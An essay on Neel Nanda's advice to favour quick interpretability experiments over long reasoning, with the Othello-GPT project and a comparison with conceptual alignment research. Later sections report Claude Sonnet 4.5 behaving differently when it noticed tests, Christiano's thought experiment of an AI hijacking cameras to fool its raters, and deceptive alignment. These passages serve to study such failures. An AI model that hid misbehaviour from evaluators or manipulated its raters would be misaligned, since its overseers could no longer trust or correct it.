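# Neel Nanda's advice to run cheap experiments rather than reason at length in interpretability research

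## What Nanda advises

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network works, using the numbers the network computes internally as well as its outputs. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, calls him one of the field's founding figures and says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Nanda wrote much of the introductory material that newcomers use. In it he repeatedly advises, to paraphrase, testing an idea if you can do so quickly instead of waiting until you have reasoned out the right next step. He has made this point in several forms to several audiences, and the alternative he contrasts with a quick experiment varies.

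A language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and ends with a score for each word or word fragment that might come next. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Nobody assigned them meanings, so researchers have to find out what they stand for. In an experiment, a researcher with access to the model can read every activation exactly, and can overwrite any of them partway through and see how the output changes.

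One of Nanda's exercises for beginners shows how small an experiment can be. It uses GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny language model. The beginner has a newer model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2, averages the activations at a middle layer for each group, and subtracts the sad average from the happy one. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. The beginner then adds this direction to GPT-2's activations as it writes text, and has the newer model rate how happy that text seems. If the ratings go up, the direction has something to do with happiness. The exercise requires no training, and on a model this small the computing takes minutes.

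Nanda calls the path from having an idea for an experiment to seeing its result a feedback loop, and he calls the loop tight when it takes little time. He cares about this because a project usually starts in confusion and each result shapes the next question, so the experiments can't all run in parallel. Shortening the loop therefore helps much more than adding computers.

### Why an experiment can take minutes

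In much of machine learning, testing an idea means training a model, but an interpretability researcher can usually start from one that somebody else has trained. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for a weekend hackathon, Nanda (2023) told participants that it was enough to "screw around in a Colab notebook" with such a model and some code copied from a demo. Colab is a Google service that runs code in the browser, with a free graphics processor. A notebook keeps the model and the data in memory between steps, so the user can change one line without starting again. TransformerLens, a software library that Nanda built, saves a model's activations as the model runs and lets the user edit them.

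The quickstart condenses a longer post, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Nanda promised that someone with the basics could run simple experiments on small models "within minutes, not hours or days". A free notebook could handle models up to GPT-2 Medium, which has roughly 300 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and he thought anything much above 7 billion was not worth the effort. By September 2025 he was recommending TransformerLens for models of up to about 9 billion parameters, and a second library, nnsight, that gives access to a hosted model with 405 billion. AI agents now do some of the coding too. In *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes months of using them for its research, and it has released a tool that lets them run experiments in notebooks.

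Training a sparse autoencoder takes a while even with good tools. This is a second network, trained to split activations into many components, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a meaning. Nanda advises starting with a smaller version of the job, by debugging on the smallest model available and training on a little data to see whether anything happens at all. He also advises building in checks that expose a failure early.

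### How the advice developed

In the longer getting-started post, Nanda warned against over-preparation, such as spending "days to weeks setting up epic infrastructure" or polishing a research proposal, and recommended some quick experiments before any heavy investment. As one way to choose a problem, he suggested picking five, trying each for a day or two, and keeping the favourite. In the quickstart, he gave similar advice to people facing his list of 200 open problems: "Try not to get paralysed by choice!" Both passages are about people who never get started rather than about experiment versus reasoning.

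In March 2023, Nanda wrote up a 20-hour project on a network trained to play the board game Othello. He attributed his speed mostly to suppressing his perfectionism. When he couldn't think of the principled way to run a test, he ran the crude one. He also warned that he had no idea whether copying him was wise, especially for beginners, who lack the experience to know which shortcuts they can take.

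In a September 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda sorted his research into three modes. In the first, he has a guess and looks for confirmation. In the second, his guess is going suspiciously well, so he tries to break it. In the third, he is confused, so he plots things and follows his curiosity, which he calls trying to "gain surface area". He credited the third mode with his biggest insights, but he also said that people underrate how useful it is to start with hypotheses. He thinks a researcher who can produce four explanations in five minutes is in a much stronger position than one who produces none, because without any expectation "it's hard to notice what's surprising", even though all four explanations are probably wrong.

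Nanda's advice became something like a rule in April 2025, when *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) told researchers to keep asking themselves "am I getting enough information per unit time?" A companion post made this the standard for ranking possible next steps. Information gain is how much a result is expected to reduce uncertainty about a question, and Nanda wants it divided by the hours needed to get the result. He therefore advises running fast experiments first, and considers a rough test that gives a hint today usually better than a conclusive one that takes weeks. His practical reason is that early in a project it is hard to tell which experiment will teach the most but fairly easy to tell how difficult each will be to carry out, so researchers may as well sort by difficulty.

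The figures come mostly from his guide for newcomers, which he last revised in September 2025.

| Time | Nanda's rule of thumb |
|---|---|
| A few minutes | Aim to make a new plot this often, if the experiments run quickly |
| 30 minutes | Before any experiment longer than this, stop and look for a faster way to learn |
| 2 hours | If you have learned nothing in this time, change approach; after two or three dead ends, feel free to change problem |
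| 1 to 5 days | Length of a beginner's throwaway projects, for the first two to four weeks of research |
| 1 to 2 weeks | Length of later sprints; afterwards, move on unless the project is going very well |
| 1 month | The most time to spend on the basics before starting research |

The 30-minute rule is the most informative of these because it ties the amount of thought to how long the experiment takes. Nanda wants researchers to pause before a long run but not before a short one, presumably because the pause could take longer than the run. The exact numbers deserve little weight, since they come from one supervisor's experience, in a guide he calls deliberately opinionated, and he cites no measurements for them.

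Nanda selects applicants to MATS in much the same way. The programme pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for several months. His call for applications, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, trying to make progress on a real interpretability problem.

### How it changes over a project

Nanda divides research into four stages: ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. How hard he pushes speed depends on the stage.

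Nanda tells beginners to skip ideation, which is choosing the problem. Good ideas require judgement that takes months or years to build, so a first project should come from a mentor or extend an existing paper. For people ready to have their own ideas, his method is mostly sitting and thinking. They open a blank document, spend at least an hour writing down at least 20 ideas, and then evaluate which are best.

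Nanda pushes hardest for speed in the next stage, exploration, when the researcher has a topic but no precise question and aims only to gain information. He thinks that working out what is going on and what the plan should be often takes more than half of a project. In his view, junior researchers get stuck here because they don't realize they are still exploring. They believe they should already have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel bad that they don't. He recommends using standard techniques that nearly always turn up something to look at, such as changing the prompt, reading examples from the dataset, or training a linear probe (a simple classifier that detects a fact from a direction in the model's activations). He doesn't much mind if a researcher believes something false for a few days at this stage, as long as they keep running experiments.

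The understanding stage starts once there is a hypothesis that evidence could count for or against. From then on, Nanda advises researchers to keep asking whether what they are learning is relevant, rather than whether they are learning anything. He still likes to find a hypothesis's most confident prediction and check it in the quickest way available, so that he can drop a bad idea early. But designing a good experiment now takes careful thought. He imagines a world in which the hypothesis is true, works out what else would have to be true there, and looks for an implication he can test. Ideally, one experiment distinguishes between several plausible explanations, though he admits researchers rarely manage this.

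In distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims and collects enough evidence to persuade a sceptic. By then it may be clear exactly which experiment would settle the matter, and Nanda is comfortable with a slow experiment if it is conclusive. The researcher also moves from flexible notebook code to sturdier software for the few procedures the project repeats. Nanda tells the people he supervises to start this stage a month before a conference deadline, partly because they notice while writing that they forgot some experiments, and some of them go back to exploring.

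So Nanda's advice to run quick experiments is mainly for the stage of a project when the researcher is still confused. Using it to argue against a careful three-week study at the end of a project contradicts his view.

### How much thinking he still asks for

Nanda usually recommends quick experiments over slow ones, over months of reading papers before writing any code, or over a search for the best possible project. He criticises reasoning in fewer places. In the interview he faulted alignment researchers who build elegant theories and never check them on real models. In April 2025 he wrote that a researcher has to accept, emotionally as well as intellectually, that there is no right answer about what to do next, only noisy evidence and a best guess to act on. He trained as a pure mathematician and says he has struggled with this himself.

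Under the September 2025 guide, a reader asked whether choosing a research area should take hours, days or weeks. Nanda replied that a weekend spent on a small project would teach a newcomer more about whether the work suits them than a lot of reading and thinking would. He added that trying things out helps less with questions about theories of change, meaning how a line of research would end up making AI safer.

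He also recommends a good deal of thinking, and seems to object only to deliberation with no time limit. Stuck researchers should set a timer for five minutes and list things to try. Before testing a hypothesis, they should spend another five minutes on ways it could be false. At least once a day they should check that they are working on the most important thing, and once a week they should check at greater length. They should write a plan with time estimates, even though they will stray from it, and spend at least an hour after each small project on what went wrong. Nanda wants researchers to do all this separately from the work itself, so that they don't worry about whether a plan is the best one while carrying it out.

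Nanda also discusses research taste, his name for the learned judgement that guides choices of problem, experiment and interpretation. He breaks it down into intuition, a conceptual grasp of the subject, a sense of which problems matter, and enough conviction to get through setbacks. He thinks a conceptual grasp is crucial in interpretability because the field is too young to have a standard method to memorise and apply. Taste develops slowly, since it can take months to learn whether an idea was any good. Nanda compares acquiring it to training a network, which starts out bad and needs a lot of varied data. By this analogy, a quick experiment gives the researcher a little training data as well as an answer. He thinks the training data matters more than the answer for beginners, which is why he tells them that a bad decision does them very little harm. This argument applies much less to someone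 with ten years in the field.

Nanda says the advice isn't for everyone. Some researchers can't decide what to do, others spend weeks on work they should have dropped, and others change projects so often that they learn nothing from any of them. He expects readers to know which problem they have and to ignore advice meant for someone else.

Since then his views have changed more on what to study than on how fast to work. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems that stand directly in the way of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level or beyond) going well, and that it would measure progress by empirical feedback. In a talk from the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described starting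 from what would have to go right and then finding a proxy task, an objective task on today's models where success should indicate progress on the real goal. The approach still includes curiosity-driven exploration, but now with a time limit. It requires more reasoning before a project begins than the 2023 posts did, but does not change the advice on how fast to work once the project is under way.

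MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a similar approach in his mentoring, which is to work out what stands between the present and a good outcome, then choose problems that can be studied in today's models, using simple methods where they are enough. Similarly, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted much of its effort from the long-term goal of fully understanding networks to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

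## Why a quick test can be worth more than further thought

Nanda gives his reasons across several posts, and together they form an argument with roughly four premises: the test takes little time and effort, intuitions about neural networks are unreliable, the result will differ depending on which hypothesis is true, and a researcher who takes a wrong turn can easily go back. All four are often true in exploratory interpretability work. Any of them can be false, though, and what the researcher should do then depends on which one it is.

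### The four premises

The time a test takes includes preparation as well as computing. If a probe trains in ten minutes but the researcher needs two days to assemble the data, the experiment takes two days. If a test requires training a new model for a month, a few days of thought beforehand add little to the total and might make the training unnecessary.

In his main write-up of the Othello project, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda calls himself an empiricist because models are confusing, researchers easily trick themselves, and "often intuitions can mislead". His reasoning applies to questions where nobody has a good theory. But some questions about networks are mathematical, and a researcher who can prove that a certain kind of classifier can't compute a certain function doesn't need to train one to check.

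A result also has to help distinguish the hypothesis from other explanations. Suppose a researcher suspects that a network represents sarcasm, and trains a probe that separates sarcastic messages from sincere ones with 85% accuracy. If the sarcastic messages contain more exclamation marks, the probe might have scored just as well on a network that represents only punctuation. The researcher has then learned almost nothing, but probably feels more confident. Using sarcastic and sincere messages with similar punctuation might fix this, but more thought about sarcasm won't.

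A researcher who holds a false belief loses whatever work they build on it before finding out. The loss is very small when each step takes an hour and the next plot may reveal the mistake, but large when a team has spent six months extending the result, or has published it and other groups have started to rely on it. In those cases it makes sense to think for longer before acting, even if the test itself is quick.

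### Steinhardt's model of research

The idea of ranking work by information per hour is older than Nanda's posts. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018) credited it, along with other changes, with ending a period of over a year in which he had made little progress. Afterwards he finished a project every four months on average.

Nanda imagines a project with several parts, all of which must succeed. He recommends starting with the parts that are likely to fail and quick to try. He used to do the easy parts first, and often had to throw them away when he found that the hard part couldn't be done. Doing the hardest part first is better but not quite right, because a part can feel hard either because it will probably fail or because it will take a long time.

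In one of Nanda's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If the easy task goes first, there is a 10% chance that it fails and saves the 240 minutes the hard task would have taken, an average saving of 24 minutes. If the hard task goes first, there is a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, an average saving of 18 minutes. So the easy task should go first.

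That calculation assumes that a failure shows up only at the end of a task. Steinhardt then assumes instead that it is equally likely to show up at any moment during the work. A task with success probability *p* that takes time *t* then has a failure rate of ln(1/*p*)/*t*. This is about 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the order reverses and the hard task should go first, by a small margin. He therefore advises looking for a quick way to learn whether each part is feasible before completing any of them. Someone who needs a large dataset, for example, can download a few thousand examples and read some before setting up the rest.

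Nobody knows the real probabilities of success, and Steinhardt says that he made his up. He sorts them into rough buckets, but with practice his estimates of how long a task will take are off by only about 30% on average. This supports Nanda's shortcut of sorting experiments by difficulty when it's unclear which will teach the most. Steinhardt's model also puts the quickest part first when all the parts have about the same chance of success.

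He is warier than Nanda about what a failed experiment shows. Someone who tries an approach once and fails may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. He prefers to find out why it failed, because the same reason may rule out a whole family of attempts. He once spent months on approaches that all failed for the same reason, which he could have seen from the data he had after a couple of weeks. His model therefore supports running quick tests and then stopping to think about the results.

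### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher thinks an idea about a network has a 30% chance of being true. To learn more, the researcher could run a one-hour test or think for eight hours, and either could mislead.

Entropy measures the uncertainty in bits. For a probability *p* it is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 bit at 50%, zero at 0% or 100%, and 0.88 bits at 30%. The information gain is the entropy before the result minus the average entropy after it.

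The test is positive 90% of the time if the idea is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so the chance of a positive result is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. A positive result raises the researcher's belief from 30% to 0.27/0.41, or 66%, and a negative one lowers it to 5%. On average, the test reduces entropy from 0.88 bits to 0.55, a gain of 0.33 bits. The table gives the same calculation for the thought and for a sloppier version of the test.

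| | One-hour test | Eight hours of thought | Sloppy one-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable if the idea is true | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Favourable if the idea is false | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Belief after a favourable result | 66% | 43% | 34% |
| Belief after an unfavourable result | 5% | 18% | 26% |
| Information gain | 0.33 bits | 0.056 bits | 0.006 bits |
| Gain per hour | 0.33 bits | 0.007 bits | 0.006 bits |

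The test is about 47 times as informative per hour as the thought. Its shorter duration accounts for a factor of eight and its greater reliability for a factor of about six, so it would still be eight times as informative per hour if the thought were just as reliable. The test remains more informative per hour as long as it takes less than about 48 hours.

The sloppy test also takes an hour, but it yields slightly less information than an hour of thought because its result hardly depends on whether the idea is true. Suppose an hour spent improving its design would turn it into the good test. That hour would add about 0.32 bits, more than forty times what the researcher would gain by thinking about the idea for an hour.

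The example understates the value of thought in two ways. It spreads the gain evenly over eight hours, when the first ten minutes are probably worth more than the last hour. It also leaves out the thinking needed to come up with the idea.

### The Othello-GPT project

Nanda's best-documented case of testing first is his 20-hour Othello project. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, and a disc can flip many times in a game.

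In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small network built like a language model, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It learned to predict a legal next move from only the list of moves so far. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet its top guess was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether its activations contained the state of the board.

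Li and colleagues used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each of the 512 activations at some layer by a learned weight and adds up the results. It produces three totals for each square, one each for black, white and empty, and the highest total determines its prediction. The best linear probes got about 20% of squares wrong, compared with 27% on an untrained network, so training had barely helped. A more powerful probe, with an extra layer in the middle, got only 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until this probe's output matched a different board, and the network's predictions changed to suit the new board. The network seemed to represent the board in a form that linear probes could not decode.

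This mattered to Nanda because much of mechanistic interpretability relies on the assumption that networks store facts as directions, which weighted sums can read. A clear exception would have made him notably more pessimistic about the field. Experts who had thought about the question disagreed. Nanda later learned that Chris Olah, a founder of the field, had predicted that the powerful probe was computing its answer from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, thought the representation was truly non-linear.

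Nanda started without a clear plan. He played Othello against a computer for up to an hour, made some standard plots, and got stuck. He then tried activation patching, which requires two inputs that differ in one detail. The researcher runs the network on both, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. A large change suggests that the activation carries information about that detail.

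Nanda ideally wanted two games with similar boards but different moves at a few key points. He couldn't think of a principled way to get them, so he took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed the last one. This made one previously legal square illegal to play. He first patched whole layers to find the few that mattered, then patched individual neurons. One neuron, L5N1393 (number 1393 in layer 5), restored 75% of the effect by itself.

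He next looked at the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, that most activated this neuron. In some, a particular square was white and its diagonal neighbour black, and in others the colours were reversed. Within a game, the pattern alternated with the turns. When he relabelled the discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "theirs", he saw that the neuron responded to a single arrangement, and a few other neurons became clearer too. He guessed that the whole network represents the board this way, and that this was why linear probes had failed.

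The guess would explain exactly why the linear probe failed. For one occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let *s* be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when *m* × *s* = +1. A linear probe working from *m* and *s* can only compute a score of the form *am* + *bs* + *c*. The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2*c*, and so do the scores for the two white cases. No choice of weights can therefore give both black cases a higher score than both white ones, although a probe with a middle layer can do so. Someone could have worked this out on paper, but only after thinking of "mine" and "theirs", an idea Nanda got from the neuron.

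Nanda's instinct was to check many more neurons before going further, but he was late for work, so he started training a probe instead. He had never trained one before. He guessed the settings and picked layer 6 because it felt late enough. Relabelling the board seemed tedious to code, so he trained separate probes on black's turns and white's, and they worked on the first long run.

If they had failed, he wouldn't have known whether to blame the idea or the settings. But if the idea had been wrong, a linear probe would have had almost no chance of near-perfect accuracy. A test that is crude in this way loses surprisingly little information. Suppose a test detects a true idea only 60% of the time but comes out positive for a false one just 2% of the time (again, invented numbers). With the same 30% prior, it yields 0.32 bits, nearly as much as the good test in the table.

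Writing up the results took Nanda much longer than getting them. He had also changed the network's moves by reversing the "mine" direction for a square, but only in a handful of cases, and he called this the weakest part of the investigation. The systematic version came in a paper, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, for which Andrew Lee ran all the experiments. The paper gives these accuracies for reading the board:

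| Method | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest state for that square at that move | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

The two linear probes differ only in their labels. Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board in 1,000 test positions by adding the probe's directions to the activations. When they flipped a disc's colour, the network's list of legal moves contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with the more elaborate method from the original study. These edits are stronger evidence than the probes alone, because a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

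### What later work found

Later work has supported the central finding. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a linear representation of the board even in a single-layer network. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, found one in networks trained on several variants of the game at once.

The most useful check came three years later, when Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well one could guess the board from who placed each disc, ignoring all later colour changes. This baseline is about 80% accurate. The old black/white linear probe scored 74% in his tests, so its accuracy was no evidence that the network tracks those changes. The mine/theirs probe scored 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

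Other work has qualified the finding. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, so it may have a shortcut for those positions. Trainees whom Nanda supervised in 2024 tentatively concluded that the network computes the board from many local rules of thumb rather than one neat algorithm. The directions may also be an incomplete description of how the network represents the board. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced the 192 separate directions (three for each of 64 squares) with one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a rule for combining them. Their probe reached the same 99% accuracy with little more than half as many parameters, and they could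 recover the original directions from it.

The finding may also depend on the training data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network allows the same continuations after two different openings that lead to the same board. The network that Nanda studied did well. A related network, trained on human championship games, had looked similar on the standard tests but failed on most pairs of openings, so it would have been wrong to generalise to it from Nanda's weekend result.

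Nanda also warned readers against generalising from the weekend. He wrote that it was only one example and that, in hindsight, he thought he had been pretty lucky that it was so fruitful. People remember it because it worked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents Othello-GPT as the best-known evidence that language models build models of the world, but surveys don't include weekend projects that produce nothing. The conditions were also unusually good. The original team had released the network, the data and the code, and a short program can calculate the true board at every move, so Nanda could tell at once whether his probe was right.

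Because of what he knew about how transformers (the type of network behind language models) compute, Nanda expected from the start to find a linear representation of something simpler than black and white. He credited that background with helping him come up with hypotheses and interpret what he saw. Even so, he missed a clue in plots he made before he tried patching. They showed parts of the network that drew only on every other move, which in Othello usually means one player's moves.

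## Research that puts concepts first

The case for testing quickly rests partly on the assumptions that mistakes are easy to undo and that a test's result will depend on which hypothesis is true. Some alignment researchers think both assumptions fail for the question they care about most, whether AI systems far more capable than today's will do what people want. They do conceptual-first research, trying to get the definitions, arguments or theorems right before running experiments.

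The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is best known for a programme of this kind called agent foundations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) is an informal survey of its problems. Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent (anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals) roughly like a person playing a board game, who sits outside the game, can hold the whole board in mind, and knows what each move will do. An AI in the real world is part of the world it acts on, so its model of that world has to fit inside it and must leave things out. The AI also has to reason about itself as a physical object whose parts can change and work against each other. *Embedded Agency* is about what good reasoning would mean under these conditions, a question that plotting GPT-2's activations is unlikely to answer.

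### Wentworth's case for definitions

John Wentworth, who researches how abstraction works, explains in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) why such questions might matter to engineers. He starts with an idea he calls obvious and stupid, which is to have people label an AI's actions as good or bad and then train it to do the good ones. The AI would learn to do what looks good to the labellers, even when they are mistaken. It might also learn some stand-in for their labels that works in training and fails elsewhere. Neither flaw does much harm at first, because things that look good usually are good. But a powerful system searches much harder for whatever scores well, so it finds cases where a high score doesn't serve the real aim. This is Goodhart's law, which Wentworth illustrates with a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of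 nails, and huge useless ones when they rewarded it for weight.

He thinks some measures don't fail this way. One is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. His example is a secure electronic device that leaks a faint radio signal. If its designers ensure that the leak has zero mutual information with the signals inside, an eavesdropper can learn nothing from it. Zero correlation isn't enough, because subtler statistics may still reveal something.

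For example, suppose the secret *X* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is *Y* = *X*². The correlation between them is zero because the positive and negative values of *X* cancel out. But an eavesdropper who sees *Y* learns whether *X* is 0, which gives them 0.92 of the secret's 1.58 bits. A designer who tested only for correlation would approve this device, however many times they repeated the test.

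Wentworth uses "True Name" for a mathematical definition that holds up under this kind of pressure, and he wants one for goals, optimisation and perhaps human values. He thinks the real test of a True Name is to show, both mathematically and empirically, that whatever meets the definition also has the other properties people expect. His programme therefore includes experiments, but they need a candidate definition to test.

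He concedes that people sometimes succeed without the definition. One-time pads, a method of encryption, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it, and markets produced decent nails before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. But he answers that people also often got encryption and markets badly wrong, and that without the definition they couldn't tell until too late. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, published in May 2026, Steven Byrnes was still looking for a robust definition of manipulation, and pointed readers to Wentworth's True Names.

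### The argument and the objections to it

Put together, the argument for getting the concepts first goes roughly like this:

1. The most dangerous behaviour may appear only in systems that nobody has built yet.
2. The first serious failure of such a system may be impossible to undo.
3. So researchers can't count on seeing the failure and then fixing it, and their tests on today's models may measure something else.
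4. So they first need concepts that will still apply to the later systems.

Researchers can now run experiments on some questions about AI behavior that they could only argue about a few years ago. In Cold Takes' *Appendices without specific countermeasures*, Ajeya Cotra wrote that it was hard to describe near-term experiments that would change her mind much, because the models of the time lacked the creativity and situational awareness to behave well just for the sake of reward. That is now at least partly out of date. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests because it had become much better at noticing tests. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of being in a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

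Byrnes raises a newer version of the worry in *Foom & Doom 2*. He accepts that Claude's mostly nice behaviour is some evidence about current language models, but he expects future AIs to be different, and he considers reinforcement learning (training by reward) less safe than pretraining on text. Nanda's team, by contrast, is betting that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will be fairly similar to today's language models. They add that if they are wrong, it is also hard to know which theoretical work would carry over.

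The claim about irreversible failure is central to Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people build something, see what goes wrong, and try again. Wentworth thinks humanity probably survives if this loop works for AI, so anyone who wants to improve the odds should work on the situations in which it breaks. A sudden jump in capabilities or a system that behaves well in order to deceive could break it, but he thinks more mundane causes are more robust. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, so they remove the messages and the software fails silently. He thinks training an AI on human approval similarly fixes some problems while making the rest harder to see.

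One difficulty is that the loop can work to varying degrees. Fields differ in how quick and clear their feedback is, and people can sometimes recast a problem so that they can iterate on it. Wentworth's advice on where to work also needs an extra assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loop has a 60% chance of working. If a year of experiments lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point when the loop works, and a year of theory lowers it by one point when the loop fails, then experiments lower the risk by 0.6 points on average and theory by 0.4. Theory is the better choice only if it makes more than one and a half times as much difference when the loop fails as experiments do when it works. It might, but Wentworth would have to show that people can make progress when the loop fails.

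The irreversibility of deploying a dangerous system is also a weak argument against training a probe on GPT-2 for ten minutes, because nothing about that experiment needs to be undone.

The argument that researchers need better concepts rests on the idea that they may not know what to test for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The generator works as intended, and he shares the plans without thinking to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. No test of how well it makes electricity would have raised that question. But theorists can overlook the right question too, and Nanda arrived at the concepts "mine" and "theirs" in Othello-GPT only by examining a neuron.

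In his interview with The Inside View, Nanda criticized people who come to alignment through theoretical arguments and play with toy models. He said they write detailed research proposals with no step for checking their "beautiful, elegant hypotheses" on the language models they care about. He called this a crucial mistake because "real models are messy and ugly and cursed". He had once assumed that all anyone could do about alignment was prove useless theorems.

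Nanda objects to the missing check, but he is happy to use toy models himself. One of his favourite results concerns induction heads, components that continue repeated text. If "Neel Nanda" appeared earlier in a passage and the latest word is "Neel", an induction head finds what came after "Neel" last time and predicts "Nanda". He and his colleagues at Anthropic found induction heads in a network with only two layers, and then in basically every model they looked at. Nanda himself checked a model with 70 billion parameters. Wentworth also wants an empirical test eventually, so the two disagree mostly about how long a researcher can safely go without one.

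### Theory with fast feedback

Conceptual work can be fast. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has described alternating between proposing a way to train an AI and looking for a plausible story in which the AI ends up strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. If he finds one, he repairs the proposal or drops it. The story needn't be likely, because he wants a training method that works in the worst case. He sees speed as one advantage of this approach, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice.

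In one proposal he considers, an AI predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. This could fail if the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It could find a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and makes them show an attractive fake scene, which would get a better rating than any real future. A researcher can think of this failure in minutes, before such an AI exists.

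Christiano also tests the stories themselves. To challenge a later proposal, he imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating physics in fine detail. He then noticed that this is impossible when the computer is part of what it has to simulate, so the story failed. He revised it to give the AI a coarser model that people still couldn't understand, which made the story a problem for the proposal again.

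Mark Xu, who developed much of his approach in conversations with Christiano, gives a smaller example in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*. Two cameras point at a diamond, and the aim is to get an AI to report whether the diamond is there. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera. A naive rule is to report a diamond whenever both cameras show one, but this fails if a thief hacks both. Xu then supposes that any hack affects both cameras at once. The diamond and the hack now play the same role in the formulas, so no rule based on the formulas could tell them apart. He takes this as a sign that his toy model leaves out something real, and he asks what that is.

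Finding a single counterexample is quick, but the cycle around it takes longer. Xu often spends a day or two on one part of the cycle, such as deciding what he wants an algorithm to do, and would start to worry after about three days. Some of his advice resembles Nanda's. He tries naive solutions early in case the problem is easy, and he prefers to explore several next steps before committing to one. But he thinks unguided exploration rarely helps, whereas Nanda is happy for a confused researcher to plot things and see what turns up.

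The main difference is whether counterexamples or measurements correct the researcher. A counterexample can refute a claim about every possible system, including those nobody has built, but someone has to think of it and judge whether it is plausible. That judgment is needed because a determined pessimist could object to any proposal on the grounds that nobody fully controls what a network learns. A measurement can turn up things nobody thought of, as happened with the Othello neuron, but it is direct evidence only about the system measured. Christiano wanted people to do theoretical and empirical work in parallel. He put the chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, and that only empirical work mattered, at perhaps 50%.

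Theory might also help with failures that are too rare to find by testing. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. ARC hopes to estimate such rates from a network's weights, without having to observe a failure. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks more efficiently than sampling does, at least when averaged over random weights. But training adds structure to a network, and one of ARC's researchers admits that they don't yet fully understand how to account for that structure in even one non-trivial case.

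Steinhardt, whose model of research favours early tests, also gives thought experiments a partial defence. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) builds on his earlier argument that AI systems often acquire abilities nobody designed as they get larger, which makes current systems an incomplete guide to future ones. In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, he imagines a network that perfectly optimises for its own goal while people train it for a different one. Such a network would have reason to behave as its trainers intended until it no longer had to, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Steinhardt is usually sceptical of such scenarios at first. Some of his scepticism fades when he considers how new abilities emerge, and the rest comes from the ways the scenarios conflict with how neural networks work. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, he gives thought experiments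 a weight of 2 in his forecasts, about a fifth of the total, compared with 4 for current machine learning.

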